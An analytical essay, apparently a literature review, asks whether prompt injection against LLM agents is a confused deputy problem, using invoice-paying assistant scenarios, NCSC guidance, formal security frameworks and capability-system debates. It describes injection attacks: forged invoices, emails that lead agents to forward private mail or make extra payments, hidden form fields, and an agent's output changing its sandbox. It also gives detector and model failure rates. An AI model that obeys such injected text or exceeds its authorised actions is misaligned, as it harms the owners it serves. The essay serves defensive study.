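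*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) accepts that prompt injection is a confused deputy problem but rejects the claim that it cannot be cured. The paper agrees that a model cannot tell genuine system instructions from an attacker's text, and gives the example of an email that tells an agent to export executives' messages. It says that its framework, Skillware, "eliminates the confused deputy vulnerability" by replacing ambient authority with capability-based security outside the model.

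David C does not fully defend the second claim either. The post says that the risk "can't be mitigated", but then lists ways to reduce it. It advises against using a language model only in systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and presumably some systems can tolerate it.

### What Hardy's remedy left alone

The contrast with classic deputies is weaker than it first looks, because Hardy's remedy, capabilities, changed how the compiler received authority without improving its judgment. Even after the remedy, the compiler could not tell from a file name what its user was entitled to do. The compiler of 1977 was also "inherently confusable" as long as it accepted bare names. Anyone who calls classic deputies curable and agents incurable may be comparing a system after its permissions were rearranged with one that has not yet had that change.

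A defender of the NCSC's position can reasonably reply that Hardy's remedy worked because the compiler could be relied on to use each capability for its proper purpose, and nothing a user typed could make it swap them. If the business owner's assistant held one capability for the mailbox and another for the bank account, the model would choose between them based on everything in its prompt, including the attacker's email. The capability would identify the authority behind a payment but would not ensure that the payment served the owner.

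This reply succeeds, but it narrows the claim. The agent lacks reliability in using the authority it holds, and designs that fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted try to make it more reliable. Its unreliability does no harm where it holds no authority worth misusing. The safety of the system therefore depends on which permissions the model can use when it reads an attacker's text, and the NCSC post's two main design rules both concern those permissions.

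### Assume the attacker holds the tools

David C's first rule is that designers should estimate the damage by assuming a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. For the assistant, that means a stranger could read all the owner's mail, write to anyone in the owner's name and pay any account. The designer doesn't have to predict what the attacker will write or how often the attack will work.

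The rule favours limits that ordinary software enforces over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. If the bank refuses to pay out more than £1,000 a day, the owner can lose no more than that in a day, whatever the assistant reads. But such limits need scrutiny too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on the list. In other cases, the agent's own output had changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it.

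### Let privileges drop to the author's

The second rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the prompt contains text by several outside authors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the natural extension is to leave the agent only what the owner and all of them may do. With $Priv(p)$ again standing for the privileges of $p$,

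$$Priv(agent) \subseteq Priv(owner) \cap Priv(a_1) \cap \dots \cap Priv(a_n).$$

In case A, the assistant opens an invoice with a false account number. Whoever wrote the invoice has no right to make payments from the owner's account, so under the rule the assistant loses that right once it reads the invoice. The money is safe whether the attacker used hidden instructions or just a false number. But a genuine supplier has no right to make payments from the owner's account either, so the rule also stops the assistant from paying a genuine invoice after reading it, which is the whole job the owner asked for.

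The rule seems to work in Case B, where the assistant refuses to forward the owner's mail because a stranger may not do so. But the assistant would also have to refuse if the owner had asked it to send the invoice to an accountant. Read strictly, the rule would even stop the assistant from opening a second message after it had opened one from outside, because a stranger may not read the owner's mail either. The assistant might then never find out which invoice was the latest.

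The rule is most useful in case C, the second payment, where removing unneeded tools doesn't help. The assistant loses even the payment tool once it has read the attacker's message, so nobody has to work out which payment served whose task. The drawback is the same as in case A, since the first payment fails too.

The rule still permits some work. Anyone may send the owner a request for money, so the assistant can read the invoice and draft a payment for approval. The defence in case A then depends on the owner noticing a wrong account number. The assistant could also act on a message from a bookkeeper who has the right to make payments, if the system can establish who wrote it. A forged sender would defeat this, as would an invoice the bookkeeper forwarded without reading closely. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's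 author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that fixed rules always involve some such loss. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores whatever outsiders write will refuse the refund even when the approval is real, but an agent that accepts such statements can be fooled by a false one. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would not solve this problem, because the email contains no suspicious instruction, only a claim that the agent cannot check from the email itself.

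They tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors of injected prompts, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors received only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised, so the test shows the limits of scanning messages more than a defect in these two products.

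A second result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to avoid the rule by training the model. When the user asked only for a summary, LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 85% of the neutral emails and 88% of those claiming authority. Both models are well behind the current frontier, but the comparison suggests that a model can be trained against familiar attacks without learning the limits of what its user asked for.

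### The lethal trifecta

Willison has proposed the less demanding rule that users should avoid giving an agent what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. In one of his examples, a single tool for the code-hosting site GitHub provided all three. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private repositories, and publish what it found there through proposed code changes.

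Case B fits this pattern exactly, and removing any one of the three elements would stop it, but it is hard to be sure that one is gone. Willison points out that loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data out. An assistant that cannot send mail might still be able to write a few words in the reference line of a payment.

Cases A and C fall outside the pattern because the attacker wants money, not data, and needs only untrusted content and a payment tool. The trifecta therefore permits much that the privilege rule forbids, including paying genuine invoices, and it does not protect the owner from false ones. But people who assemble agents from ready-made tools can apply it without redesigning anything, and Willison wrote it largely for them.

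Fogel mentioned Meta's related "Rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. According to Poireault, Fogel thinks both rules help limit damage but are not complete defences, since researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

### The position in 2026

Models have become much harder to inject since the NCSC post. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested a model it released in July 2026. It also reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained an automated attacker to find remaining weaknesses because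 its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor, still records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

These results suggest that the residual risk is smaller but do not show that it has been eliminated, and the NCSC has not withdrawn its position. In May it joined agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in publishing the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance uses "confused deputy" to describe a case where an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. It says that controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk,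 non-sensitive tasks.

The NCSC followed this in August with interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For higher-risk uses, it recommends running agents in sandboxes and giving them access only to what the task requires, with credentials that expire quickly where possible. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

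## The view that it is a separate failure, about the task and not the permission

The NCSC's advice focuses on what an agent can access. Some researchers think this leaves out what is distinctive about prompt injection. When the assistant in case B forwards private mail, it uses permissions that both it and its owner have. It goes wrong by taking on a task its owner never set. On this view, a classic confused deputy is a failure about permissions, prompt injection is a failure about tasks, and either can happen without the other.

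The view needs a definition of prompt injection that refers to the task and not to permissions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) defines it as any input that makes a model deviate from the task in its prompt. In the paper's example, a model has to fix the problems in a bug report, and a sentence in the report tells it to create a backdoor as well. The paper excludes bogus inputs that merely mislead the model because "they do not fundamentally alter the underlying task". By this definition, cases B and C are prompt injection, but case A is not if a false account number alone caused the failure.

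### What the principal intended

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) contrast the new problem with the classic one. They studied an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web address in the conversation, so an attacker's text can enter the prompt without the user asking to see it. A principal is someone on whose behalf the deputy acts. In the classic problem, they write, the ambiguity is about which principal the deputy serves, while in theirs it "concerns what the principal intended".

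The contrast fits the examples reasonably well. Hardy's compiler had two principals, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and a write request didn't show which of them it was for. The assistant has one principal, its owner. It has to work out what the owner wants, and the email in case B leads it to the wrong answer.

But Lan and colleagues explain the ambiguity by saying that the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request from instructions in a fetched page, which is a problem of identifying who wrote the instructions. An agent that could do so would identify the instruction to forward mail as a stranger's, and would have little reason to treat it as something the owner might have intended. Lan and colleagues also treat the two problems as compatible. They end by calling the agent "a modern confused deputy", and the defences that worked best in their tests were controls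 on network requests, which don't depend on how the model interprets what it reads.

### An agent that does exactly what the user asked

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper division between classes of attack on agents that click, type and submit forms in a user's logged-in browser. In the confused-deputy class, a user asks the agent to send a message through a contact form, and the page has a hidden field containing an attacker's address. The agent fills in the form and submits it, as the user asked, and a copy of the message goes to the attacker. Irshad and colleagues call this agent "a confused deputy, not malfunctioning".

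They put indirect injection in a different class, where text on the page sets a goal or adds an action. For example, a user asks for the main point of an article that contains an instruction for the agent to delete the user's account. The remaining classes cover buttons with misleading labels, payees that change after the user has approved a payment, and addresses that resemble one the user named.

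The defence uses different rules for the first two classes. Before an irreversible action, ordinary code reads the real recipient and amount from the form and shows them to the user in a part of the browser that the page cannot alter. The code flags the action as risky if the recipient or amount does not appear in the user's instruction, which catches the contact form. It also flags the action if the instruction called for nothing irreversible, which catches the deleted account.

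For the invoice assistant, the second rule would do nothing, because the owner asked for a payment. The first would flag the forwarded mail in case B and the extra payment in case C. It would also flag the payment in case A and every payment of a genuine invoice, since the owner's request contains no account number.

The tests give some support to keeping the classes apart. Irshad and colleagues tested three models without any confirmation step. The inflated payment and the disguised transfer succeeded on all three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the injected instruction to delete an account. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions can't help much when the page contains none. One exception to the pattern is that the contact form attack also failed on Gemini. No attack succeeded on any model with the confirmation card in place, but the "user" in these tests was a program that refused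 every action flagged as risky.

Irshad and colleagues also use the term more broadly, calling any browser agent "a textbook confused deputy". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes manipulation through injected content part of the definition of a confused deputy, which would exclude Hardy's compiler.

### Four properties and a permission graph

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) gives each failure its own formal definition. It begins with the sources of everything an agent reads, such as users, files, websites and the agent's own earlier output. At any moment, some sources are authenticated, such as a logged-in user, and others, such as web pages, are not. In the permission graph $R$, a pair $(s_1, s_2)$ means that source $s_1$ may access or influence source $s_2$. The agent is also a source and has its own permissions.

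An action is secure if it has four properties. In the paper's example, an assistant finds recipes and orders ingredients. Task alignment means that the user's objective is one the agent may pursue and that its actions as a whole still serve that objective. The assistant violates this if it starts buying a frying pan. Action alignment applies to each individual action, so the assistant violates it by looking up medical records while suggesting recipes, even if all its other actions concern dinner. Source authorization requires that the instructions behind an action come from authenticated sources. Data isolation requires that information flow only where the graph allows, so the assistant may not tell one user another's grocery budget.

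Nobody yet knows how to reliably automate the judgments needed to check these properties, so Siu and colleagues represent those judgments as oracle functions, which are assumed to return the right answer. One identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and another traces each input to its sources. A third, $H_a$, returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't.

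Suppose the agent follows an instruction whose sources form the set $\mathbf{s}_x$. Indirect prompt injection occurs when

$$\exists s \in \mathbf{s}_x : s \notin S_{auth} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a = 0,$$

where $S_{auth}$ is the set of authenticated sources. In words, somebody without the standing to give orders gave one, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A confused deputy occurs when

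$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

Here $s_{user}$ is the authenticated user who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent answers because it does have access. Permission to use a resource appears only in the definition of a confused deputy, which, unlike the definition of injection, doesn't mention an objective.

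| Case | Is the source of the instruction authenticated? | Does the action serve the user's objective? | Does the user lack the permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | Yes, it is the user who ran the compiler | Yes, output goes where the user wanted it | Yes, for BILL | Confused deputy |
| A: changed account number | No | Disputable | No | Injection or nothing |
| B: forwarded mail | No | No | No | Injection |
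| C: second payment | No | No, the owner asked for one payment | No | Injection |

Under these definitions, the compiler and case B are different failures, as the view requires. But the attacker in case B does lack permission to read the owner's mail. This doesn't count under the definition of a confused deputy because the attacker is not $s_{user}$. If we instead check the permissions of whoever wrote the instruction, case B satisfies both definitions. The separation therefore depends on whose permissions we compare with the agent's. Gallo's definition had the same problem with who counts as the requester. Siu and colleagues say that their framework covers one agent acting for one authenticated user and does not fully address several principals. The framework can represent an attacker only as an untrusted source, without permissions to compare with the agent's.

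Case B may also violate data isolation, if the graph gives the outsider no access to the owner's mail. The failure would then be partly about permissions, even within this framework.

Case A is harder to classify. The framework counts an input as an instruction if it caused an action, so a bare account number qualifies, and its source is not authenticated. The result then depends on $H_a$, which would return 0 if it were all-knowing, because the supplier goes unpaid, but it receives only the action, the session history and the objective. A genuine invoice and a forged one can produce histories that differ only in a few digits, and unless the right number appeared earlier, neither history shows which digits belong to the supplier.

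### The recipe page that chose a payment method

An example in the same paper exposes the problem. The user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and a recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular stored payment method. Siu and colleagues say that task alignment and action alignment both hold, because the assistant is still buying dinner and the payment serves that purpose. They still call this a security violation because it breaches source authorization, since only the user should decide how to pay.

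They then combine the four properties into one formula for a secure action. Its source-authorization part requires, for every source $s$ of an instruction, that

$$s \in S_{auth} \quad \text{or} \quad H_a = 1.$$

The second alternative is justified because a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the assistant to act on the baking temperature, even though nobody has authenticated the recipe page. But the paper has already stated that $H_a = 1$ for the payment, so the condition holds and the test fails to catch an action that the paper's text calls a violation.

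The problem goes beyond this example, because action alignment, another part of the combined formula, requires $H_a = 1$ for every secure action. Any action that meets this requirement also meets the source-authorization condition, so deleting source authorization from the formula would change nothing. This contradicts Siu and colleagues' claim that each of the four properties is necessary.

Data isolation might still block the payment if the graph contained no link from the recipe page to the shop. But the shopping list has to travel from that page to the shop, and a link that allows the list through also allows the payment method through. A finer graph could block the payment by treating the payment method as a separate resource that the page may not influence, but that would be a permission check.

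The definitions of particular attacks don't cover the example either. It is not indirect prompt injection, because the action serves the objective, nor a confused deputy, because the user holds every permission involved, including permission to pay with their own card. It is resource substitution, because an outsider has chosen the resource. Checking whether the task changed cannot detect this, since the task is intact. The framework does catch Hardy's compiler, another case of resource substitution, but only because the user there lacked permission to write to BILL.

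### Authority over a decision

By July the group had changed its definition. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, treat indirect prompt injection as a violation of source authorization whether or not the action serves the user's task, which removes the contradiction over the recipe page. They also call injection "the confused deputy problem (Hardy, 1988) in agent form", because the agent uses its own authority for a request whose source has none. Largely the same researchers had defined the two failures separately no more than four months earlier.

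The definition of action alignment also changed. An action is now aligned if it serves the objective the agent is currently pursuing, whether or not that objective is authorised. Once the assistant in case B has adopted the attacker's task, forwarding the mail counts as aligned, and the failure is classed as a violation of source authorization and task alignment instead.

Siu and colleagues went through all 45 injection tasks in the benchmarks AgentDojo and WASP and found for each an ordinary situation in which a user might ask for the same action. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment could be theft or a tenant updating the rent. They conclude that an attack cannot be identified from the action alone. This supports part of the separate-failure view, since a check that the user has permission would allow both changes. But it doesn't show that the changed task is what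 matters, because the source of the request also distinguishes the two cases.

The July definition does not yet explain why an agent may take a baking temperature from an unauthenticated page. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They count planted content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A recipe may settle the oven temperature but not the payment method. Content can be an injection under this definition without being an instruction or changing the task.

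In their example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the user says that the order record determines the refund. The record authorises \$899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy to claim \$1,074.99. This is an injection because the refund amount should come from the order record. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false reason would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for it.

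On this view, the classification of case A depends on the owner's instructions. If the owner has said that payments go only to verified bank details, a new account number on an invoice is an injection. If the owner lets each invoice determine the account, the same forged invoice is misinformation. The distinction is clear but slightly uncomfortable, because the same thief gets the money either way.

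Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases in which the attack corrupts a decision inside the user's own task. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models, none of them the newest. Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against a policy written for the task, lowered this only to 15.4%. A filter that removes suspicious text did much better overall, but attacks that made false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for attacks that stated a new objective.

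These figures seem to conflict with evidence that Siu and colleagues cited in March. On AgentDojo, restricting the agent to the tools its task required had cut attack success by 88%. But most of AgentDojo's attacks give the agent a new task, which often needs a tool the original task did not. An attack that alters a refund uses the refund tool, which the user's task already needs. The restriction's success against task substitution is therefore poor evidence that it protects against resource substitution.

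Injected instructions can also stay close to the task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks designed to produce a nearly correct result, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. On all seven models, these succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed target. On a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the success rate on language tasks rose from 3.2% to 36.7%.

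*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about whether the task changed. The first is whether the attacker wants different actions or only different contents for the same actions, and the second is whether the attacker wants the user's task completed. In case A, the attack adds no task and the assistant performs the expected actions, but the supplier goes unpaid. In cases B and C, the attack adds a task, so the assistant performs an extra action, but it may still pay the invoice correctly.

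### Mistaking who is speaking

None of these definitions explains why a model follows a stranger's text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that the model mistakes who is speaking. The role labels in a prompt, such as user or tool, are supposed to identify the speaker, but Ye and colleagues argue that models infer a passage's role largely from how it sounds. If text in a web page reads like a user's request, the model then gives it a user's authority despite its label.

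To test this, they measured which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same, the classifiers could learn only the labels' effects. They then applied the classifiers to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool output. If labels determined the role a model assigns internally, the classifiers should have identified these messages as tool output. On four models, the average probability assigned to the user role stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

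The measurement also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the model represented the injected request as the user's before it generated any output. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. In a separate experiment, they reworded injected text so that it kept its argument but no longer resembled the role it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that the resemblance causes the failure.

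The classifiers were tested only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism may be weaker in the largest models. Ye and colleagues also leave open whether the mechanism explains other kinds of injection.

This view explains case B well. The assistant mistakes a stranger's instruction for the owner's, as Choi and colleagues' notation for instruction injection describes. The same mistake may explain Lan and colleagues' ambiguity about intention, since a model that attributes the forwarding request to the owner has no reason to doubt that the owner wants the mail forwarded. Case A doesn't require this mistake. The assistant can recognise the invoice as an invoice, give it no authority to issue instructions, and still copy down the wrong account number.

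Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a related account that covers more cases. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, including who sends it and under what authority. They argue that many injections falsify one of these details so that the requested action appears appropriate. Role confusion corresponds to a false sender. A false claim that the department head has approved a refund concerns authority instead, and it could mislead a model that has correctly identified who wrote the email. They also found that when one message contained several requests, authorisation for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. Something similar may happen in case C, where the owner's approval of one payment seems to cover the second.

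### What harm a wrong task can do

People who regard prompt injection as an ordinary confused deputy problem can accept most of this, but they reply that a wrong task does harm only by using authority the attacker lacks. An instruction to forward mail achieves nothing if the assistant has no access to a mailbox, and an attacker who could already read the mail would not need the assistant. In their view, role confusion explains how the deputy becomes confused, and the confusion matters because the deputy has permissions.

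Surapani and colleagues roughly hold this view. They list three differences between agents and the operating-system case: a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, authority passes through a longer chain of people and programs, and the hostile request arrives as content instead of an explicit call. They still consider the confused deputy the clearest way to understand the failure.

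According to *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), which builds on Gallo's work, a confused deputy occurs when a request causes a program to use authority that does not belong to that request. Like Gallo's own rule, this forbids the forwarding in case B. The definition does not mention tasks, but somebody has to decide which permissions belong to the request, and can do so only by considering what the owner asked for. Both views therefore depend on the task, but they use it at different times. Gallo's scheme settles the permissions before the assistant has read anything from a stranger. $H_a$ judges each action later, using a history that may already contain the attacker's text, and Siu and colleagues concede that a language model standing in for $H_a$ may judge badly under attack. Settling permissions early is safer, but it is difficult when the account number is in an invoice the assistant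 has not yet opened.

The reply also has trouble with attacks that use no permission. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to compare three suppliers' bids, and text in one bid makes it recommend that supplier. The owner follows the recommendation and signs the contract personally. The supplier was entitled to send a bid, and the assistant only read documents and wrote an answer. The harm came from the owner's trust in that answer. Zhang and colleagues would say that the supplier had no authority to determine the recommendation. In that sense of "authority", the reply holds for every injection, because they define injection that way. If authority means the power to act on a resource, as it did in Hardy's compiler example, the reply fails here, because the assistant did nothing with the owner's resources that the owner had not asked for.

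## What capability theorists count as a confused deputy

Much of the disagreement so far comes from people defining "confused deputy" differently. Gallo asks who lacked a privilege, Siu and colleagues compare the agent's permissions with its user's, and many security writers use the term whenever somebody tricks a program. Capability-system designers, who took the idea from Hardy, use definitions that are narrower than popular usage in some respects and wider in others. These definitions lead to different conclusions about prompt injection.

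### A resource designated by someone else

Designers of capability systems discuss this question on the cap-talk mailing list. Miller posted a chatbot's explanation of the problem there in March (*Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, 2026). Alan Karp, a capability researcher who also works on AI agent safety, found several common misreadings in it and offered a definition that Karp says most people understand: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

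Jonathan Shapiro, who wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* with Miller and Ka-Ping Yee, called this a useful start and added a second step, in which the deputy has no way to associate the permission it intends to use with the resource it is using. Karp objected that some certificate systems provide a way to do this, and Miller explained that Shapiro meant systems without capabilities. Both steps fit Hardy's story, in which the user designated BILL and the compiler had no way to specify which authority its request relied on.

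Neither step requires the deputy to make a mistake. Karp (2026), later that year in *Confused deputy*, asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot have this vulnerability. Miller replied that the attack, "despite the name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Hardy's compiler was not wrong about anything it could have known. If Ye and colleagues are right that models mistake a stranger's text for their user's, an agent under prompt injection may well be wrong, so the name "confused deputy" may fit the agent better than it fits the compiler.

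Karp's definition covers case A, in which the assistant uses its payment permission on an account designated by a forged invoice. It covers the second payment in case C for the same reason. Case B fits if the attacker specifies which mail to forward. If the attacker asks only for anything interesting, the model chooses the messages itself and the fit is looser. But the definition mentions only the resource, so it includes cases B and C by leaving out the action, which is what distinguishes them from case A.

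It also covers paying a genuine invoice, because the supplier is "someone else" too. This makes sense because Karp uses "confused deputy" as short for "confused deputy vulnerability", and a compiler that will write to any file a user names is vulnerable even if all its users are honest.

Shapiro's step is harder to apply because the assistant has only its owner's authority, whereas the compiler had two authorities and no way to choose between them. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program "that must manage authorities coming from multiple sources", and by that wording the assistant is barely a deputy. We could count the author of each email as another source with very little authority. The assistant would then lack a way to request a payment on the invoice author's authority alone, a request the bank would refuse. But their next sentence defines a confused deputy more loosely, as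 one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. That describes case B well, so people on either side of the argument can quote the 2003 paper.

Karp excludes some cases in which a deputy obeys an attacker. In the July thread, Douglas Crockford imagined an attacker who asks a deputy for its private key and gets it. Karp replied that this is not a confused deputy vulnerability and repeated the definition. An email that makes the assistant reveal its owner's bank password would presumably fall outside the definition too, though it is as much a prompt injection as case B.

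The answer to Karp's question about proof was that a capability system can contain a confused deputy. William Leslie pointed out that a deputy could put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one. An agent's software does something similar when it runs whichever tool the model names. Miller said that a deputy is safe if it designates resources only with capabilities, but that many ordinary deputies don't meet this strict condition. Karp had made a related point in 2022, that a deputy can avoid the error with capabilities but must use its own permissions without them.

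### When the deputy calls the attacker

Hardy's attacker initiated contact with the deputy by running the compiler, whereas an agent usually initiates contact with the attacker by opening an email or fetching a page. *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp 2025) posed a similar puzzle to the cap-talk mailing list. The thread is not about language models, so applying it to agents is an inference.

Alice keeps one file for each letter of the alphabet and adds each word to the files for the letters it contains. Bob runs a service that tells her which files to update. For "cab", an honest Bob names the files for A, B and C. A malicious Bob names a different file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions, even though Bob has no permission to write to any of her files.

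Karp argued that the flaw is the same as in Hardy's story. One party designates a file and another writes to it, and the vulnerability comes from separating designation from authorisation. The remedy is also the same. Alice gives Bob a capability for each file she is willing to let him designate, and he answers by returning one of them, so he can no longer direct her to a file for which he has no capability.

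Gernot Heiser disagreed, arguing that Alice has given Bob authority over all her data, which makes him "a malicious trustee" and "essentially root", the Unix account that can do anything. Karp answered that root could write to the files directly, while Bob can only tell Alice what to write. Raoul Duke, another participant, thought the direction of the call mattered. Alice asked for instructions and had the chance to check them, but a print service that receives a malicious job never asked for it. Duke also held that a deputy has to be somebody else, and Alice is acting for herself. Matt Rice suggested calling the puzzle the "dual" of a confused deputy, with the arrow reversed, but Duke replied that a dual is not the same thing.

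Capability theorists already accept cross-site request forgery, in which the browser itself fetches the attacker's page, as a confused deputy attack, so the direction of the call seems a weak reason to exclude the puzzle. Close (2009), in *ACLs Don't*, traces this attack to an error in access control lists, which record who may use each resource. These lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because the messages between the principals do not retain the information needed to decide. Close blames the same error for clickjacking, in which a page lures a visitor into clicking a concealed button on another site.

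A bank that receives a forged request can identify the visitor's login but not the page that issued the request. Likewise, in all three invoice cases, it can identify the owner's assistant but not the email. A browser, however, can keep track of which page issued a request and pass that on to the bank. A language model combines the owner's instruction with the email before any request exists, so the source may be lost inside the deputy as well as between programs, leaving the assistant no reliable record to pass on.

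Heiser's objection is stronger. An owner who lets each invoice determine the account has trusted invoice writers with that choice, much as Alice trusted Bob, and the forger in case A abuses that trust. The owner in case B never asked anybody which mail to forward. But if the model follows whatever it reads, anyone who can send an email is "essentially root", regardless of what the owner intended. David C's rule of assuming that the attacker holds every tool leads to the same conclusion.

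David Nicol asked whether acting on information makes someone a deputy of whoever supplied it, and worried that, if so, there would be no natural limit to what counts as a deputy. Karp answered by separating access control from application-specific matters, such as whether a computed result is correct. By that standard, the supplier whose bid misleads the assistant into a bad recommendation has not exploited a confused deputy, because nobody used a permission on a resource that the supplier chose.

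Mike Stay raised a different problem. Alice has 26 files, one for each letter, and wants every word in a file to contain that file's letter. If she gives Bob capabilities for all 26 files, he can't touch her tax records, but he can still make her put "cab" in the file for Z. To prevent that, the capability would also have to check the word. Stay later admitted he had lost sight of Karp's exploit, which only involved writing to the wrong file, and agreed that it was a confused deputy problem. His point about purposes still holds, because a capability that doesn't check what is written can't ensure that a file is used as intended.

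Alice could instead give Bob capabilities for just files A, B and C. But she would have to work out the right files first, and then she wouldn't need Bob. The owner has much the same difficulty in case A, where the account number is in an invoice that the assistant hasn't opened yet.

Alice's program asks for file names and writes to files. Bob can choose the names, but he can't give the program another task. The thread therefore supports calling case A a confused deputy, even though the assistant fetched the invoice itself. It supports that label less strongly in cases B and C, where the fetched text supplies a task.

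Later in the thread, Karp responded to Nicol's example of a pizza shop employee with dyslexia who writes down wrong addresses. Karp said that deliberately giving the employee a confusing address would exploit a known vulnerability, but not the kind Karp meant, which is confusion about whose rights to use. A prompt injection that works through odd wording or a misreading by the model resembles the attack on the employee, while one that works because the model treats a stranger's words as the owner's is closer to confusion about rights.

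### The Trojan horse and the confinement problem

Hardy mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse. On a system like Tymshare's, a program runs with the authority of the user who starts it. If the program's author has hidden harmful code in it, the program can use that authority to harm the user. For example, a game might copy its player's private files to a place where the author can read them.

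In a Trojan horse attack, the victim runs a program that the attacker wrote, and the program misuses the victim's authority. Honest staff wrote Hardy's compiler, which misused its own authority when the attacker ran it. Case B looks more like the Trojan horse because the owner runs the assistant and supplies the authority it misuses.

Butler Lampson described a closely related difficulty, the confinement problem, in 1973. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone else. The program could save the data in a file that its author can open, or send it in a message. It could also encode a little of the data in the bill for its services or in the timing of its work. The customer usually cannot establish what the program will do, so a guarantee has to hold even if the program uses every channel it can reach. Theorists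 therefore treat the program as hostile. This assumption does no harm if the program is honest, provided that it can still do its job.

Miller and colleagues explain how capabilities can provide such a guarantee. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs. Alice can give Bob a capability for Carol only if Alice already holds capabilities for both. A transfer therefore cannot connect two programs that had no path between them. If a group of programs has no connection to the outside, its members cannot create one, however they cooperate. This argument depends only on the connections, not on how the programs behave. Jasvir Nagra relied on the same principle in the thread *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety* (2026). For Nagra, safety in a capability system comes from the capabilities somebody granted, and trying to infer intent later is no substitute.

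There is a good case for treating an agent under task substitution this way. The attacker's text determines what the program does, the victim runs the program, and nobody can inspect a language model well enough to rule out that it will follow the text. We can even regard the email as the Trojan horse and the assistant as the machine that runs it, since the email is disguised as an invoice just as the Trojan horse is disguised as a game. A designer who accepts this view doesn't need to know how the injection works or how often it succeeds.

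The Trojan horse is a less convincing description of the agent, though. A Trojan horse is malicious from the day its author writes it, whereas the assistant serves its owner until it reads an email with injected instructions, and in case B it may still pay the real invoice correctly in the same run. The attacker also has less control over the assistant, because hidden code runs as written while injected text often fails. And the owner only means for the assistant to read the email, not to run it.

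Confinement also prevents only some of the harm. It would help in case B, because a confined assistant could not send the owner's mail to a stranger. Case C involves no leak. The money leaves through a payment channel the owner opened on purpose, and confinement does not control how a program uses a permitted channel.

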